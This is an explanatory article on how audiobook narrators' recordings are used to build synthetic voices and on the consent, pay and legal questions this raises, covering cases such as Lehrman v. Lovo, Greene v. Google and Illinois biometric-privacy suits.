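# Consent, licensing and payment for human voices used to train synthetic narrators

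## How a recorded voice becomes a synthetic narrator

A synthetic narrator is a computer-generated voice that reads texts aloud for recordings such as audiobooks. Speech companies make these voices from recordings of people. Audiobook narrators are an attractive source because they read clearly for hours at a time in quiet rooms, and the printed text they read from can serve as the transcript.

Authors and publishers turn to synthetic narrators mostly because human narration costs more than many books would earn back. Amazon's company Audible runs the Audiobook Creation Exchange (ACX), a marketplace where authors hire narrators. ACX put industry rates at roughly $200 per finished hour for narration and another $200 for editing and mastering, Rijo reports in *Explaining AI narration* (2026). A finished hour holds about 9,300 words, so a 93,000-word novel takes ten hours and costs around $4,000.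 Audible's chief executive, Bob Carrigan, told the London Book Fair in March 2026 that fewer than two million audiobooks exist, compared with 100 to 150 million titles in print and ebook, according to Audible. Spotify gave lower figures in September 2026, with about one million audiobooks and more than 40 million ebooks. On either count, at most about one book in forty has an audio edition.

To make a synthetic edition, the author or publisher uploads an ebook file. Software expands numbers, dates and abbreviations into words. A speech model trained on recordings of human voices then generates the audio sentence by sentence, and somebody checks the pronunciation.

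### One recording, three uses

A developer could add the narrator's recording of that ten-hour novel to the training data of a base model, a general speech model trained on many speakers. Training software adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) until the speech it generates from a text comes close to the recorded speech. The developers of OmniVoice, a model that covers more than 600 languages, trained it on 581,000 hours of speech, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026). The narrator's ten hours would make up less than one part in 58,000 of that data. The finished model consists of weights and contains no audio files, though the developer may well keep the audio in a separate dataset.

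A listener would not normally recognize an individual training speaker in the speech a foundational voice model generates. SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union, includes this in its definition of such a model, given in its *Frequently Asked Questions* about a 2024 agreement with the company Ethovox. The definition says that no individually identifiable characteristics may remain recognizable in the generated speech. This is a promise rather than a test result, and the evidence from tests is more limited. *PromptSpeaker* (2023) generated voices from 20 written descriptions and calculated how far each was from the nearest speaker in the training set. The distances were closer to those between two different people than to those between two clips of the same person, so the new voices most likely did not match anyone in the training data. The test was small, covered only one system, and used computed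 distances rather than listeners' judgments.

Most older multi-speaker systems could speak only in the voices of the people in their training data, as Google researchers explained in *Speaker Generation* (2021), so contributors could expect to hear their own voices in the output. Adding a voice could mean hiring an actor, booking a studio and retraining the model.

The developer could also use the ten hours to make a voice replica, a model or setting that generates speech recognizable as one particular person's voice. The usual method is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training a finished base model on the narrator's recordings so that its weights shift towards her voice. The purpose is for listeners to recognize the speaker. The Audio Publishers Association's *June 2026 News Roundup* (2026) reports that Michael Caine let a company clone his voice for an audio edition of Homer's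 *Odyssey*. The value of that licence lay in listeners knowing the voice was his.

Fine-tuned speech models retain detectable traces of the people whose voices trained them. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech models on two collections of recordings, then tried to identify whose voices had been used without looking at the weights. Their score is the chance that the test ranks a speaker who was in the data above one who was not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It stayed above 0.80 and approached 1.0 in the strongest settings. Tests for whether a particular recording had been used scored 0.80 to 0.90, which suggests that the models retain traces of single takes as well as the general sound of the speaker. The study covers only fine-tuned models, so it does not show that anyone could find one narrator among the 581,000 hours used to train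 a base model.

Zero-shot voice cloning needs almost none of her ten hours. It means imitating a voice from a short sample, without further training on that voice. Three to ten seconds will do for current systems, and *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) describes models that manage with three, including for voices absent from their training data. Cai and colleagues write the process as a function, which in slightly simplified form is:

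generated speech = F(text, reference clip; θ)

Base-model training and fine-tuning both use the narrator's recording to change the model's weights. Zero-shot cloning leaves the weights unchanged and uses her recording only as an input, along with the text to be read.

Many systems first pass the clip through a speaker encoder, which turns audio of any length into a speaker embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents how the speaker sounds. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes a recent example. Other systems give the model the clip itself to continue in the same voice. Afterwards, the operator may have saved the clip, the embedding or both. Deleting them removes the replica, but anybody with access to the model and another few seconds of the narrator's audiobook can make it again. For this reason, research on speaker unlearning, which aims to stop a model from reproducing a given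 speaker's voice, now extends to people who were never in the training data, as in Lee, Shin and Lee's *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026).

A narrator whose recordings are used anonymously in a base model may never be audible in it, but she helps it produce recognizable imitations of other people. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018), an early study of imitating speakers from outside the training set, found that the copies typically came closest to the right person only if the synthesizer had trained on a large enough set of speakers. Someone who would happily contribute to a neutral reading voice might still object to helping a model imitate others.

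In the experiments in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When a real clip was paired with a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" in 83% of trials. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices. However, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* cautions that a clone may be less convincing to people who know the original voice well, and a narrator's regular listeners have often spent hundreds of hours listening to that voice.

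Listeners may notice the acting before the voice. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses the reference clip mainly to establish who is speaking and adapts the delivery to the new text. A clone made this way sounds like the narrator but does not perform a scene as she would.

Rijo describes most commercial voice products as offering stock voices built from many unidentified speakers and sold under invented names, such as Apple's Madison and Jackson. But the book trade's metadata standard, ONIX, has separate codes for a synthetic voice and for a synthetic voice based on a real actor. The Audio Publishers Association and its British counterpart mapped AI voices onto ONIX in guidelines of December 2024.

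### Who holds the recording and who signs with whom

An ordinary audiobook involves a narrator, a producer, a rights holder and a platform. The narrator performs the text, and the producer, who is often the narrator working in a home studio, records and edits it. The rights holder is the author or publisher who owns the right to make an audiobook of the text. The platform, such as Audible or Spotify, sells or streams the result. AI narration adds a speech-model developer. Amazon, Apple and Google fill two of these roles, running platforms and also offering synthetic voices.

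The rights holder usually hires the narrator, either directly or through a producer. Direct hiring is common among independent authors, and titles made through ACX account for more than 31% of Audible's catalogue, according to Audible's *2025 a year of innovation insights and exciting new releases*. The narrator delivers finished files, and the rights holder normally gets both the files and the right to sell them. The rights holder signs a separate contract with a distributor or platform to put the book on sale. When a publisher produces the audiobook, the narrator is typically not a party to that second contract, and she has no contract with a speech-model developer.

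A developer looking for recordings can deal with whoever has the files. Rijo reports that around the time Apple launched its synthetic narrators in January 2023, human narrators discovered that the distribution agreement of Findaway Voices, an audiobook distributor, gave Apple a licence to train machine-learning models on their audiobook files. After a meeting with SAG-AFTRA, Findaway and Apple agreed in February 2023 to halt the practice.

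Synthetic narration involves agreements between different parties. In the tool that Spotify offers to self-published authors, the author uploads a manuscript, the speech company ElevenLabs supplies the voice and Spotify distributes the audiobook. The author deals with Spotify. If the voice is based on a real person's, that person's agreement is with the voice supplier, and the author will probably never see it. For a replica of a named narrator, the narrator signs an agreement with the developer or a platform, as in Audible's programme for replicas of professional narrators. Ethovox also requires written consent from every performer whose recordings it uses in its base model.

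### How narrators earn their money

Most narrators work for a per-finished-hour fee, a royalty share or a mixture of the two. Under the first arrangement, a narrator is paid for each hour of completed audio, however long the work took. At ACX's rate of about $200, she earns about $2,000 for a ten-hour novel, or about $4,000 if she also edits and masters it, regardless of sales. Under a royalty share, she receives a percentage of the audiobook's sales. This lets an author with no budget hire her, but she bears much of the risk that the book won't sell.

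Studio fees and royalty shares both pay for one performance of one book, and neither clearly covers a recording that is later used to produce other books. A voice replica can read for a thousand hours after a single session, so a fee based on studio hours would leave nearly all of its use unpaid. A royalty share suits a replica better, because each title it reads has its own sales. It suits base-model training poorly, because no particular sale can be traced to any one contributor.

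When an audiobook uses a stock voice, the narrator gets no share of the royalty. Amazon opened its Virtual Voice tool to self-publishing authors in November 2023, setting list prices between $3.99 and $14.99 and paying a 40% royalty. In 2022, Google paid publishers 52% of revenue on titles with its automatic narration. Rijo records both payments, which went to authors and publishers. Any money the people behind the voices earned came from the developer.

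### How much AI narration there is

AI narration accounts for very little US audiobook revenue. The Audio Publishers Association put US audiobook sales at $2.43 billion in 2025, up 9% on the year before, with 0.03% of that, or roughly $730,000, coming from AI narration. Price reproduced the association's release in *Audio Publishers Association Reports Audiobook Sales Jump 9% to $2.43 Billion* (2026). Only 16% of audiobook listeners had ever heard an AI-voiced title.

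A writer at Self-Publishing Advice, the Alliance of Independent Authors' site, doubts the 0.03% figure. Publishers reported 750,000 active titles, 43% more than a year earlier, and the writer suspects that AI narration explains much of that growth. The survey's coverage also gives some reason for doubt. The 2023 edition drew on data from 28 publishers, according to the Audio Publishers Association's *APA Sales & Consumer Data*. Audible was one of them, but a survey of that kind could easily undercount self-published authors, who are the main users of free synthetic voices.

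A rough check suggests that the figure may be low but not absurd. Audible has announced more than 50 million minutes of listening to AI audio, according to Friedman's *US audiobook sales increased 9 percent last year*. That equals about 83,000 complete listens to a ten-hour book. At Virtual Voice's original list prices, those listens would bring in between $0.3 million and $1.2 million, which is of the same order as the figure. The comparison is loose because the minutes may cover a different period and other countries, and many people listen by subscription.

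Supply is growing faster than demand. Amazon's Virtual Voice had produced more than 40,000 titles on Audible by May 2024, though that count is now out of date (Cader, *KDP Virtual Voice Beta Has Produced Over 40,000 Audible Titles*, 2024). In November 2026 Spotify opened its audiobook creation tool to authors in 21 more markets. The company said that registrations had more than doubled since the US launch and that over 60% of uploaded manuscripts reached publication (Albanese, *Spotify Expands Audiobook Creation Tools for Indie Authors to 21 New Markets*, 2026). Each author can make up to five audiobooks at no charge.

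The share of US audiobook listeners willing to try AI narration fell from 70% in 2025 to 61% in 2026. A survey that Audible commissioned in 11 markets found that half would try it, as Dupuy reported in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026* (2026).

In *Who is Narrating the Future?* (2026), Cox describes a Frankfurt Book Fair study in which 85% of the 85 respondents used AI somewhere in audio production, but only 17% used it in more than six phases of their work. The 85% could include a studio that uses AI to clean up background noise and still hires human narrators for all its work, so the figure doesn't show how common synthetic narration is.

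### What a permission has to settle

Before the narrator of the ten-hour novel agrees to anything, she needs to know which use she is allowing, since "AI training" could mean contributing to a base model in which nobody could hear her voice, or creating a replica that her own listeners would recognize. She also needs to know how long the permission lasts, and whether that period limits only the making of new audiobooks or also the sale of those already made. The price has to cover future output, even though nobody knows on the day of recording how much there will be. The agreement also has to state how the permission ends, which is simple for a stored clip or embedding but much harder for weights already trained on her voice.

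## Permission to copy a recognizable voice

US law treats a recording and the voice on it separately. The author or publisher who commissioned an audiobook usually owns the recording, while the narrator keeps whatever rights she has in the sound of her voice. A company that buys the files from the publisher may therefore still need the narrator's permission to make a voice replica from them.

### What copyright leaves out

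Copyright would not help the narrator much against a replica, even if she owned the recording. The owner of a sound recording can stop others from duplicating, remixing or distributing the actual sounds in it. But the US Copyright Act lets anyone make a new recording that only imitates those sounds, however closely. A replica reading a different novel produces new sounds, so this rule allows them.

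The right of publicity covers some of what copyright leaves out. It gives people a legal right to control commercial use of their identity, which in many places includes their voice. In the United States, it exists only under state law, and some states have no such law, as the lawyer James Gatto points out in *Voices on Trial*.

The best-known case on imitated voices is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1988. Ford's advertisers had licensed a song for a commercial and hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler's recording of it as closely as possible. The court held that a voice is more personal than any work of authorship, and it let Midler sue even though copyright gave her no claim. It limited the ruling to cases where someone deliberately imitates a distinctive, widely known voice to sell something. Very few audiobook narrators are as well known as Midler,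 so the case helps them less than it may seem to.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

In July 2025, J. Paul Oetken, a federal judge in New York, applied copyright and publicity law to AI replicas of two working voice actors, neither of them a celebrity. Lovo, which sells text-to-speech software by subscription, had asked him to dismiss the actors' lawsuit. When deciding such a request, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025) is therefore based mostly on the actors' version of events, although Lovo had acknowledged making the two voices from their recordings.

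In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" messaged Linnea Sage on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. The actors say he was Tom Lee, a founder of Lovo. When Sage asked what the recordings were for, he answered that they were test scripts for radio ads, that only people inside the company would hear them, and that they would "not require rights of any sort". She asked again whether anyone would broadcast them and got the same answer. Lovo paid her $400.

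In May 2020, a Lovo employee using another anonymous account hired Paul Lehrman and told him that the recordings were for internal, academic research only. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that nobody would use the scripts for any other project, and then for confirmation that nobody would rearrange them. The employee agreed to both in writing before Lehrman delivered anything, and Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200.

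Three years later, in July 2023, the two actors listened to an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and heard a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had cooperated on the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling Lehrman's voice under the name "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". According to the complaint, Kyle Snow was the software's default voice. When the actors' lawyers wrote to Lovo, the company replied that it had full permission, that sales of the two voices were negligible and that it had removed them anyway. The actors say both voices remained available.

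They brought sixteen claims. Oetken ruled on them on 10 July 2025 as follows.

| Claim | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages set out the work, the price and the limits on use |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Survived | A recognizable digital copy counts as use of a person's voice |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived in part | Lovo allegedly promised its subscribers commercial rights that it could not give |
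| Copyright: Sage's actual recording in Lovo's promotional material | Survived | Lovo reproduced the recording itself and had no licence for promotion |
| Copyright: training the model | Dismissed, with leave to amend | The complaint did not explain what training is |
| Copyright: the replicas' output, and customers' use of it | Dismissed | New sounds that imitate a recording do not infringe it |
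| Federal trademark law: false association | Dismissed | The actors sold their voices as a service and did not show that they worked as brands |
| Federal trademark law: false advertising | Dismissed | The statute does not cover false statements about licensing, and Lovo openly sold the voices as clones |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The false promises were already part of the contract claim, and the actors named no loss that fraud law would repay |
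| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces them |

The Civil Rights Law claim matters most for anyone whose voice a company has copied. New York forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without that person's written consent. Lovo argued that the law did not cover digital replicas of living people, because the state legislature had added only replicas of dead people when it amended the law in 2021. Oetken rejected this argument. New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can count as a person's portrait, so the legislature had no need to add living people. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait", and he thought that selling the voices under invented names made no difference.

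The claim nearly failed because of when it was filed. This law gives a person one year to sue from when the offending material first appears, and Lovo had published much of it more than a year before the suit. But republishing material restarts the one-year period, and Lovo's software kept generating new clips in the actors' voices. Oetken thought this might well count as republishing and left the question for a later stage, when there would be evidence. If other courts agree, a narrator who discovers an old replica would still have time to sue as long as people are using it to make new audiobooks.

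In discussing the consumer protection claim, Oetken also noted that Lovo's subscribers could themselves be liable under the Civil Rights Law. An author who publishes an audiobook using a stock voice would face the same risk if the supplier never got written consent from the person behind that voice.

### The messages and the training claim

The contract claim survived because the actors had asked what the recordings were for before delivering them. Lovo objected that a few chat messages from anonymous accounts could not form a binding contract, because New York requires some agreements to be in writing and signed. Oetken found that the messages covered everything important and that a screen name could serve as a signature. Fiverr's standard terms gave buyers much broader rights, letting them use a voice-over "forever and for any purpose" except advertising and commercials, which cost extra.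 Lovo relied on those terms as permission to train its model, but Oetken held that the messages had plausibly overridden them. An actor who accepted the same job without asking what it was for would have had a much weaker answer to Lovo's argument.

Oetken dismissed the copyright claim over training without deciding whether training on someone's recordings is lawful. The actors repeatedly alleged in their complaint that Lovo had used the recordings to train its model, Genny, but never explained what that involved, even in general terms, so he could not tell which of a copyright owner's rights Lovo had allegedly infringed. He let them try again and suggested that the fix might be straightforward. Lovo had also raised fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but only in a single sentence, and Oetken left the question open. Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami read the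 ruling the same way in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*.

Lehrman and Sage filed a second amended complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases. Lovo again moved to dismiss the training claim, but before the hearing planned for 16 June 2026 it filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a business's assets. Oetken paused the case in late May. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities estimate cannot have included much for the actors' claims. The pause left the training question undecided, and the case had not reached trial despite rulings in the actors' favour.

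### Why a voice is a poor trademark

Trademark law is federal and does not require fame, but it may be a poor substitute for publicity law in states where publicity law is weak. Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work as a trademark, if customers treat it as a sign of where a product comes from. But clients paid Lehrman and Sage to read scripts, so the voice was the product itself. He compared this to an earlier case about a calendar with photographs of Babe Ruth. Everyone recognized Ruth, but the photographs only showed what was in the calendar and did not indicate who had made it.

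He also had a practical worry that an established actor might be able to sue a newcomer who happened to have a similar voice, because trademark liability does not depend on whether the imitation was intended. His other practical worry was that people can sign trademark rights away. Jacques Cousteau had assigned all his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, which later succeeded with a trademark claim against his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her own business. A narrator who sold trademark rights in her voice could end up in a dispute with the buyer over her own work.

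Lehrman and Sage offered little evidence that the public treated their voices as brands. A narrator with a large following might do better, but being known to listeners would not be enough on its own.

### Greene v. Google

Google's NotebookLM turns uploaded documents into a podcast with AI hosts. David Greene, a former host on NPR, the US public radio network, says that the default male host has his sound, cadence and mannerisms. He had no business relationship with the product and learned of the resemblance from journalists and NotebookLM users. In *Complaint*, Greene (2026) accused Google of "deliberate acts of theft". He sued in a California state court under the state's publicity statute, its judge-made right of publicity, its unfair competition law and the law of unjust enrichment.

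Google denies copying David Greene's voice. A spokesperson said the NotebookLM voice came from a professional actor the company had paid, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. Greene's evidence includes a forensic analysis that gave 53–60% confidence that Google had trained the voice on his recordings. If that figure is a probability, it is not much better than chance. The analysis also concerns how Google made the voice, whereas Greene's claims depend mainly on how it sounds. His complaint allows for this by alleging that Google deliberately made the host sound like him, whatever technical means it used.

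Google first tried to have the case decided under copyright law. Federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that cover the same ground, and Google argued that Greene's complaint was about copies of his radio and podcast episodes. It moved the case to federal court on that basis in March 2026, and Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to state court on 23 July. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) rests on the difference between what goes into a model and what comes out. Greene's claims were about the output, a voice that sounded like his, and a voice is outside the subject matter of copyright. Google replied that Midler's case had involved a human mimic, but Breyer thought this made no difference because the principle was about imitating voices in general.

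The distinction he drew could hurt other claimants. He contrasted Greene's case with *Laws v. Sony*, where copyright law displaced a singer's claim that was entirely about a sample from her own recording. In a footnote he added that copyright law would also displace Greene's claim if he meant to argue that copying the recordings was itself unfair. So a narrator can use state publicity law against a replica that listeners recognize, but she may well fail if her only complaint is that a company copied her audiobooks to train a model. The remaining copyright claim might belong to her publisher.

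Back in state court, Google filed a demurrer, an argument that a complaint gives no legal grounds for a claim even if everything in it is true. Coats reported on 29 October in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026) that the judge had overruled it. The case could therefore go ahead, but the ruling does not establish that Google copied Greene's voice or that the two voices are alike.

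Much depends on how Google made the voice. If it hired an actor whose normal speaking voice happens to sound like Greene's, there was no deliberate imitation of the kind in Midler's case. If it chose the actor for his resemblance to Greene, or directed him to sound like Greene, the facts would be very close to Midler's. Greene may find the publicity statute harder to use than the judge-made right, because the court in *Midler* held that the statute did not apply when the commercial used the imitator's own voice. Proof that Google had trained on Greene's recordings would help him under the statute, because he could then argue that Google had used his own voice.

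### Berlin and Beijing

Courts in Germany and China have awarded money for AI copies of voices. The German claimant, Manfred Lehmann, is best known for dubbing Bruce Willis and also narrates audiobooks. IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims 'Yippee-ki-yay'* (2025) reports that a YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers and an online shop used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice in two videos. The YouTuber argued that he had bought the AI voice and so had the right to use it, particularly for satire. The videos were about the German government of the time, according to FGvW's *The individual voice in the crosshairs of Artificial Intelligence*.

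The Regional Court Berlin II held that the general right of personality in German constitutional law includes a right to one's own voice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator (Regional Court Berlin II)*. Neither satire nor freedom of expression justified the use of the voice. The court treated an AI imitation the same as one by a human impersonator, according to PPC Land's *German court rules AI voice cloning violates personality rights*.

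On 20 August 2025, LG Berlin II (2025) ordered the YouTuber to pay €4,000 and a further €1,155.80, both with interest, plus the costs of the case. CMS's *Lehmann v. YouTube* (2026) describes the €4,000, or €2,000 per video, as a notional licence fee, which is roughly what the YouTuber would have paid if he had asked first. Copying first and paying later would still be cheaper for someone who expects to get caught only some of the time, although legal costs reduce the advantage.

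The Beijing case was closer to the ordinary audiobook trade. A voice artist surnamed Yin had recorded for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The company gave them to a software developer with permission to use and modify them, and the developer made a text-to-speech voice that other businesses resold. Yin had not agreed to any of this. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court held that copyright in the recordings did not include a right to let others make an AI copy of her voice. It ordered the media company and the developer to pay her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000.

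An audiobook publisher that gave a narrator's recordings to a speech company without asking her would be in much the same position as that media company. The Chinese ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but American courts make the same distinction between the recording and the voice.

The two courts treated buyers differently. In Berlin the YouTuber had to pay even though he had bought the voice from someone else. The Beijing court did not order damages from the businesses further down the supply chain because it found them not at fault. Oetken's view of Lovo's subscribers is closer to the German approach. A publisher that sells audiobooks in several countries can't safely rely on a supplier's assurance that the supplier has all the rights, and would do better to ask for the speaker's written consent.

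### Laws written for replicas

Tennessee passed its ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act) specifically to address AI replicas. The Act took effect in July 2024 and added voice to the parts of a person's identity that the state already protected. Unlike the California statute in *Midler*, it covers simulations as well as a person's actual voice, as long as people can readily identify whose voice it is.

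The ELVIS Act also applies to people who distribute software whose primary purpose is to make unauthorized replicas of a person. A website offering copies of one famous narrator would be an obvious target. A general speech model that can clone any voice from a few seconds of audio is a much harder case, because it also has many legitimate uses, which its developer would say are its main purpose.

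New York's 2021 amendment separately covers digital replicas of dead people, while living people rely on the older sections that Lehrman and Sage used. Oetken applied those sections to speech synthesis even though they were written long before it existed. States with a broadly worded publicity law may therefore not need a new one to cover replicas, though a new one would save claimants from having to argue that the existing law applies.

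The NO FAKES bill would create a federal right to control digital replicas of one's voice and appearance. A bipartisan group of senators introduced it within days of a US Copyright Office report that described an "urgent need" for more consistent federal protection. The bill was still a proposal when Gatto wrote about it, soon after the Lovo ruling. The case for a federal law is fairly strong for audiobooks, which sell nationwide. Under state law, two narrators could have quite different rights even if the same company copied their voices in the same way.

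### How close the likeness must be

Under these rulings and statutes, likeness depends on whether people would recognize the person, though the tests vary and none sets a numerical threshold. New York courts look at the "quality and quantity of the identifiable characteristics". The Berlin court considered whether a significant part of the public assumed that the claimant was speaking. The Beijing court asked whether the public, or people in the relevant field, could connect the voice with the artist from its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. The Beijing test suits narrators best, since frequent audiobook listeners may recognize a voice that other people would not.

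Lehrman and Sage easily met the standard for an early stage of a case. They had statements from people in the industry who recognized the voices, and they could quote Lovo's advertising, which called its copies "practically indistinguishable" from the real thing. A developer that advertises the accuracy of its cloning gives claimants evidence that the copied voice is recognizable. At trial, the statements from colleagues would carry less weight, because people who agree to help usually know in advance whose voice they are supposed to hear.

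The Berlin evidence was better in this respect. Unprompted comments under the videos showed that viewers thought Lehmann had recorded them. According to CMS, the videos' failure to disclose the use of AI also counted against the YouTuber. A clear label might have prevented the mistake about who was speaking, but it would not necessarily have made the use lawful, since listeners can know that a voice is synthetic and still recognize whose it is. Lovo sold its voices openly as AI, and Oetken still let the publicity claim go ahead.

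A controlled listening test would be more convincing than either kind of evidence. Listeners in the voice-clone experiments sometimes mistook two people with similar voices for one speaker, so confusion among a few listeners proves little. A claimant could play listeners recordings of her own voice, the disputed synthetic voice and several strangers who sound like her. If listeners matched her with the synthetic voice far more often than with the strangers, it would be hard to attribute the resemblance to chance.

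Similarity alone may still not be enough. Lehrman and Sage could show that Lovo had their recordings and had made the voices from them, so coincidence was never a serious possibility. Greene has no such admission from Google. With millions of adult speakers, many people must sound very much like somebody else, and a rule based only on resemblance would let the first person to become known block the use of similar voices. That is a good reason to also ask for some evidence of copying or deliberate imitation. But the developer holds the records of how it made a voice, and the person whose voice it may have copied usually can't see them before suing.

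Oetken stressed that Lovo had allegedly copied the actors' voices whole, which he distinguished from taking separate features such as tone or pitch. If a developer blended one narrator's timbre with another's pacing until neither was recognizable, probably neither could bring a publicity claim. The same goes for the thousands of people whose voices are used to train a base model but are never audible in its output. According to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026), book narrators who object to that use have sued under other laws, including the Illinois biometric privacy statute, and Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the suits in the summer of 2026.

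## Permission to use recordings as training data

A speech company might train a base model on a narrator's ten-hour recording of a novel without anyone hearing her voice in the output. Publicity law would give her little protection, because her claim would depend on people recognizing her. She could argue that the training was itself a commercial use of her voice. Seven Illinois residents who sued Google and Meta in 2026 included publicity claims, but they describe products that "mimic" them, so their argument also depends on how the output sounds.

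Other laws apply earlier, when a company copies a recording or measures the voice on it. Copyright protects whoever owns the recording. Biometric privacy and data protection laws protect the speaker, so a narrator may be able to use them even if her publisher owns the audio.

### The Illinois biometric law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face. The act does not define a voiceprint. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg distinguishes voiceprints from plain recordings because making a voiceprint involves analysing features such as pitch, tone and cadence to tell speakers apart.

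Before a company collects someone's voiceprint, it must tell her in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and she must sign a written release. A publisher that owns the recording can't sign for her unless she has authorized it to. The company must also publish a policy for destroying the data when it has served its purpose or within three years of her last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The company can't sell or profit from the data, faces restrictions on disclosing it, and must keep it reasonably secure.

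People can sue under the act without proving that they lost money. The damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual losses if those are higher. Citing *Clay v. Union Pacific*, a federal appeals court decision from April 2026, the seven plaintiffs want a separate award for each of five duties they say the companies breached. On that reading, one speaker could recover $5,000 to $25,000 from one company. With 10,000 Illinois speakers in a training set, the total would be $50 million to $250 million. Amazon faces a larger possible class over Alexa's Voice ID feature, which recognizes who is talking. A judge estimated that class at nearly 1.2 million people, according to Legal Newsline.

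A narrator who lives and records in another state probably can't sue under the Illinois act. Texas has a similar law that also covers voiceprints, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims under that law, and Google settled with the state for $1.375 billion over voiceprints and face data from Google Photos and Google Assistant.

### Nine lawsuits in May 2026

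The audiobook narrators Lindsey Dorcus and Victoria Nassif joined five journalists and podcasters in suing Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, NVIDIA, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. One of the journalists, Alison Flowers, is not part of the cases against Amazon and Apple, according to *Illinois Journalists, Actors, and Vocal Artists File Class-Action Lawsuits*, a press release from the plaintiffs' law firm, Loevy + Loevy. The suits are all proposed class actions, in which the plaintiffs ask to represent everyone in the same position.

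Dorcus has recorded more than 200 audiobooks from a home studio in Chicago. Nassif has narrated novels by Arab and Palestinian American authors in Levantine Arabic accents. In *Marin v. Alphabet* (2026), the case against Google, they allege that publishers can now buy synthetic narration from Google for a tiny fraction of the $250 to $400 per finished hour that human narrators charge. The plaintiffs want damages, and they want Google to identify the sources of its training data and either destroy its speech models or retrain them without the plaintiffs' recordings.

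The plaintiffs suing Google and Meta emphasize that both companies ask permission in other circumstances. Google requires a recorded consent statement from anyone whose voice its cloning products copy. According to *Marin v. Meta Platforms* (2026), Meta licensed the voices of Judi Dench, John Cena and three other celebrities for its assistant, reportedly for millions of dollars each. Meta also withheld from Illinois and Texas a feature that translates people's videos using an imitation of their own voices. These facts suggest that the companies knew about the law and could have asked for consent. But they all concern recognizable copies of a particular person's voice, and a company could reasonably get permission for those while believing that it needed none to train a base model.

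### From an audiobook to an alleged voiceprint

The plaintiffs have no document showing that Google trained on their recordings, so they rely on circumstantial evidence. Google disclosed in October 2024 that the model behind its NotebookLM podcasts had trained on "hundreds of thousands of hours of speech data", without naming the sources. Audiobooks would be well suited to training such a model. The plaintiffs also cite a *New York Times* report from April 2024 that Google had trained AI models on audio from YouTube. Dorcus can also argue that Google already has copies of her audiobooks, because Google Play Books sells them. Nassif's link to Google is weaker because she doesn't name Google Play among the shops that sell hers.

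The next steps in the alleged chain come from Google's published research. SoundStream, a program that compresses audio, turns a recording into a sequence of codes called acoustic tokens. Google's researchers wrote that these tokens capture details "such as speaker characteristics or recording conditions". AudioLM then trains a language model to predict the next token in the sequence. The plaintiffs argue that this training puts the speakers' characteristics into the model's weights, where they amount to voiceprints. They also point to Google's cloning product, Chirp 3, which makes a "voice cloning key" from as little as ten seconds of audio. Google's documentation describes this key as "a text-string representation of your voice data".

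This chain has problems. Acoustic tokens preserve a speaker's characteristics because software must be able to turn them back into sound. An MP3 file preserves them for the same reason, and few people would call an MP3 of an audiobook a voiceprint. The cloning key is much closer to a voiceprint, but Chirp 3 makes it when a customer asks to clone a voice, so its existence does not show that Google made a key for every speaker in its training data. The fact that a model has learned from a voice also does not mean that anyone could find that voice in its weights. Cai and colleagues did identify training speakers in their tests, but only in fine-tuned models.

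A training method that uses speaker embeddings would help the plaintiffs much more. In Google's 2018 study of transfer learning from speaker verification, researchers computed these embeddings with a network trained to tell people apart and fed them to the speech synthesizer. Developers may also use embeddings while preparing data, to separate the speakers in a podcast or group clips by voice. A company that did this with Dorcus's audiobooks would have measured her voice in a way that could distinguish her from other people, even if it later deleted the embeddings and the finished model never sounded like her. The plaintiffs allege that Google's pipeline produced embeddings, but only Google's records could confirm that it did so for their recordings.

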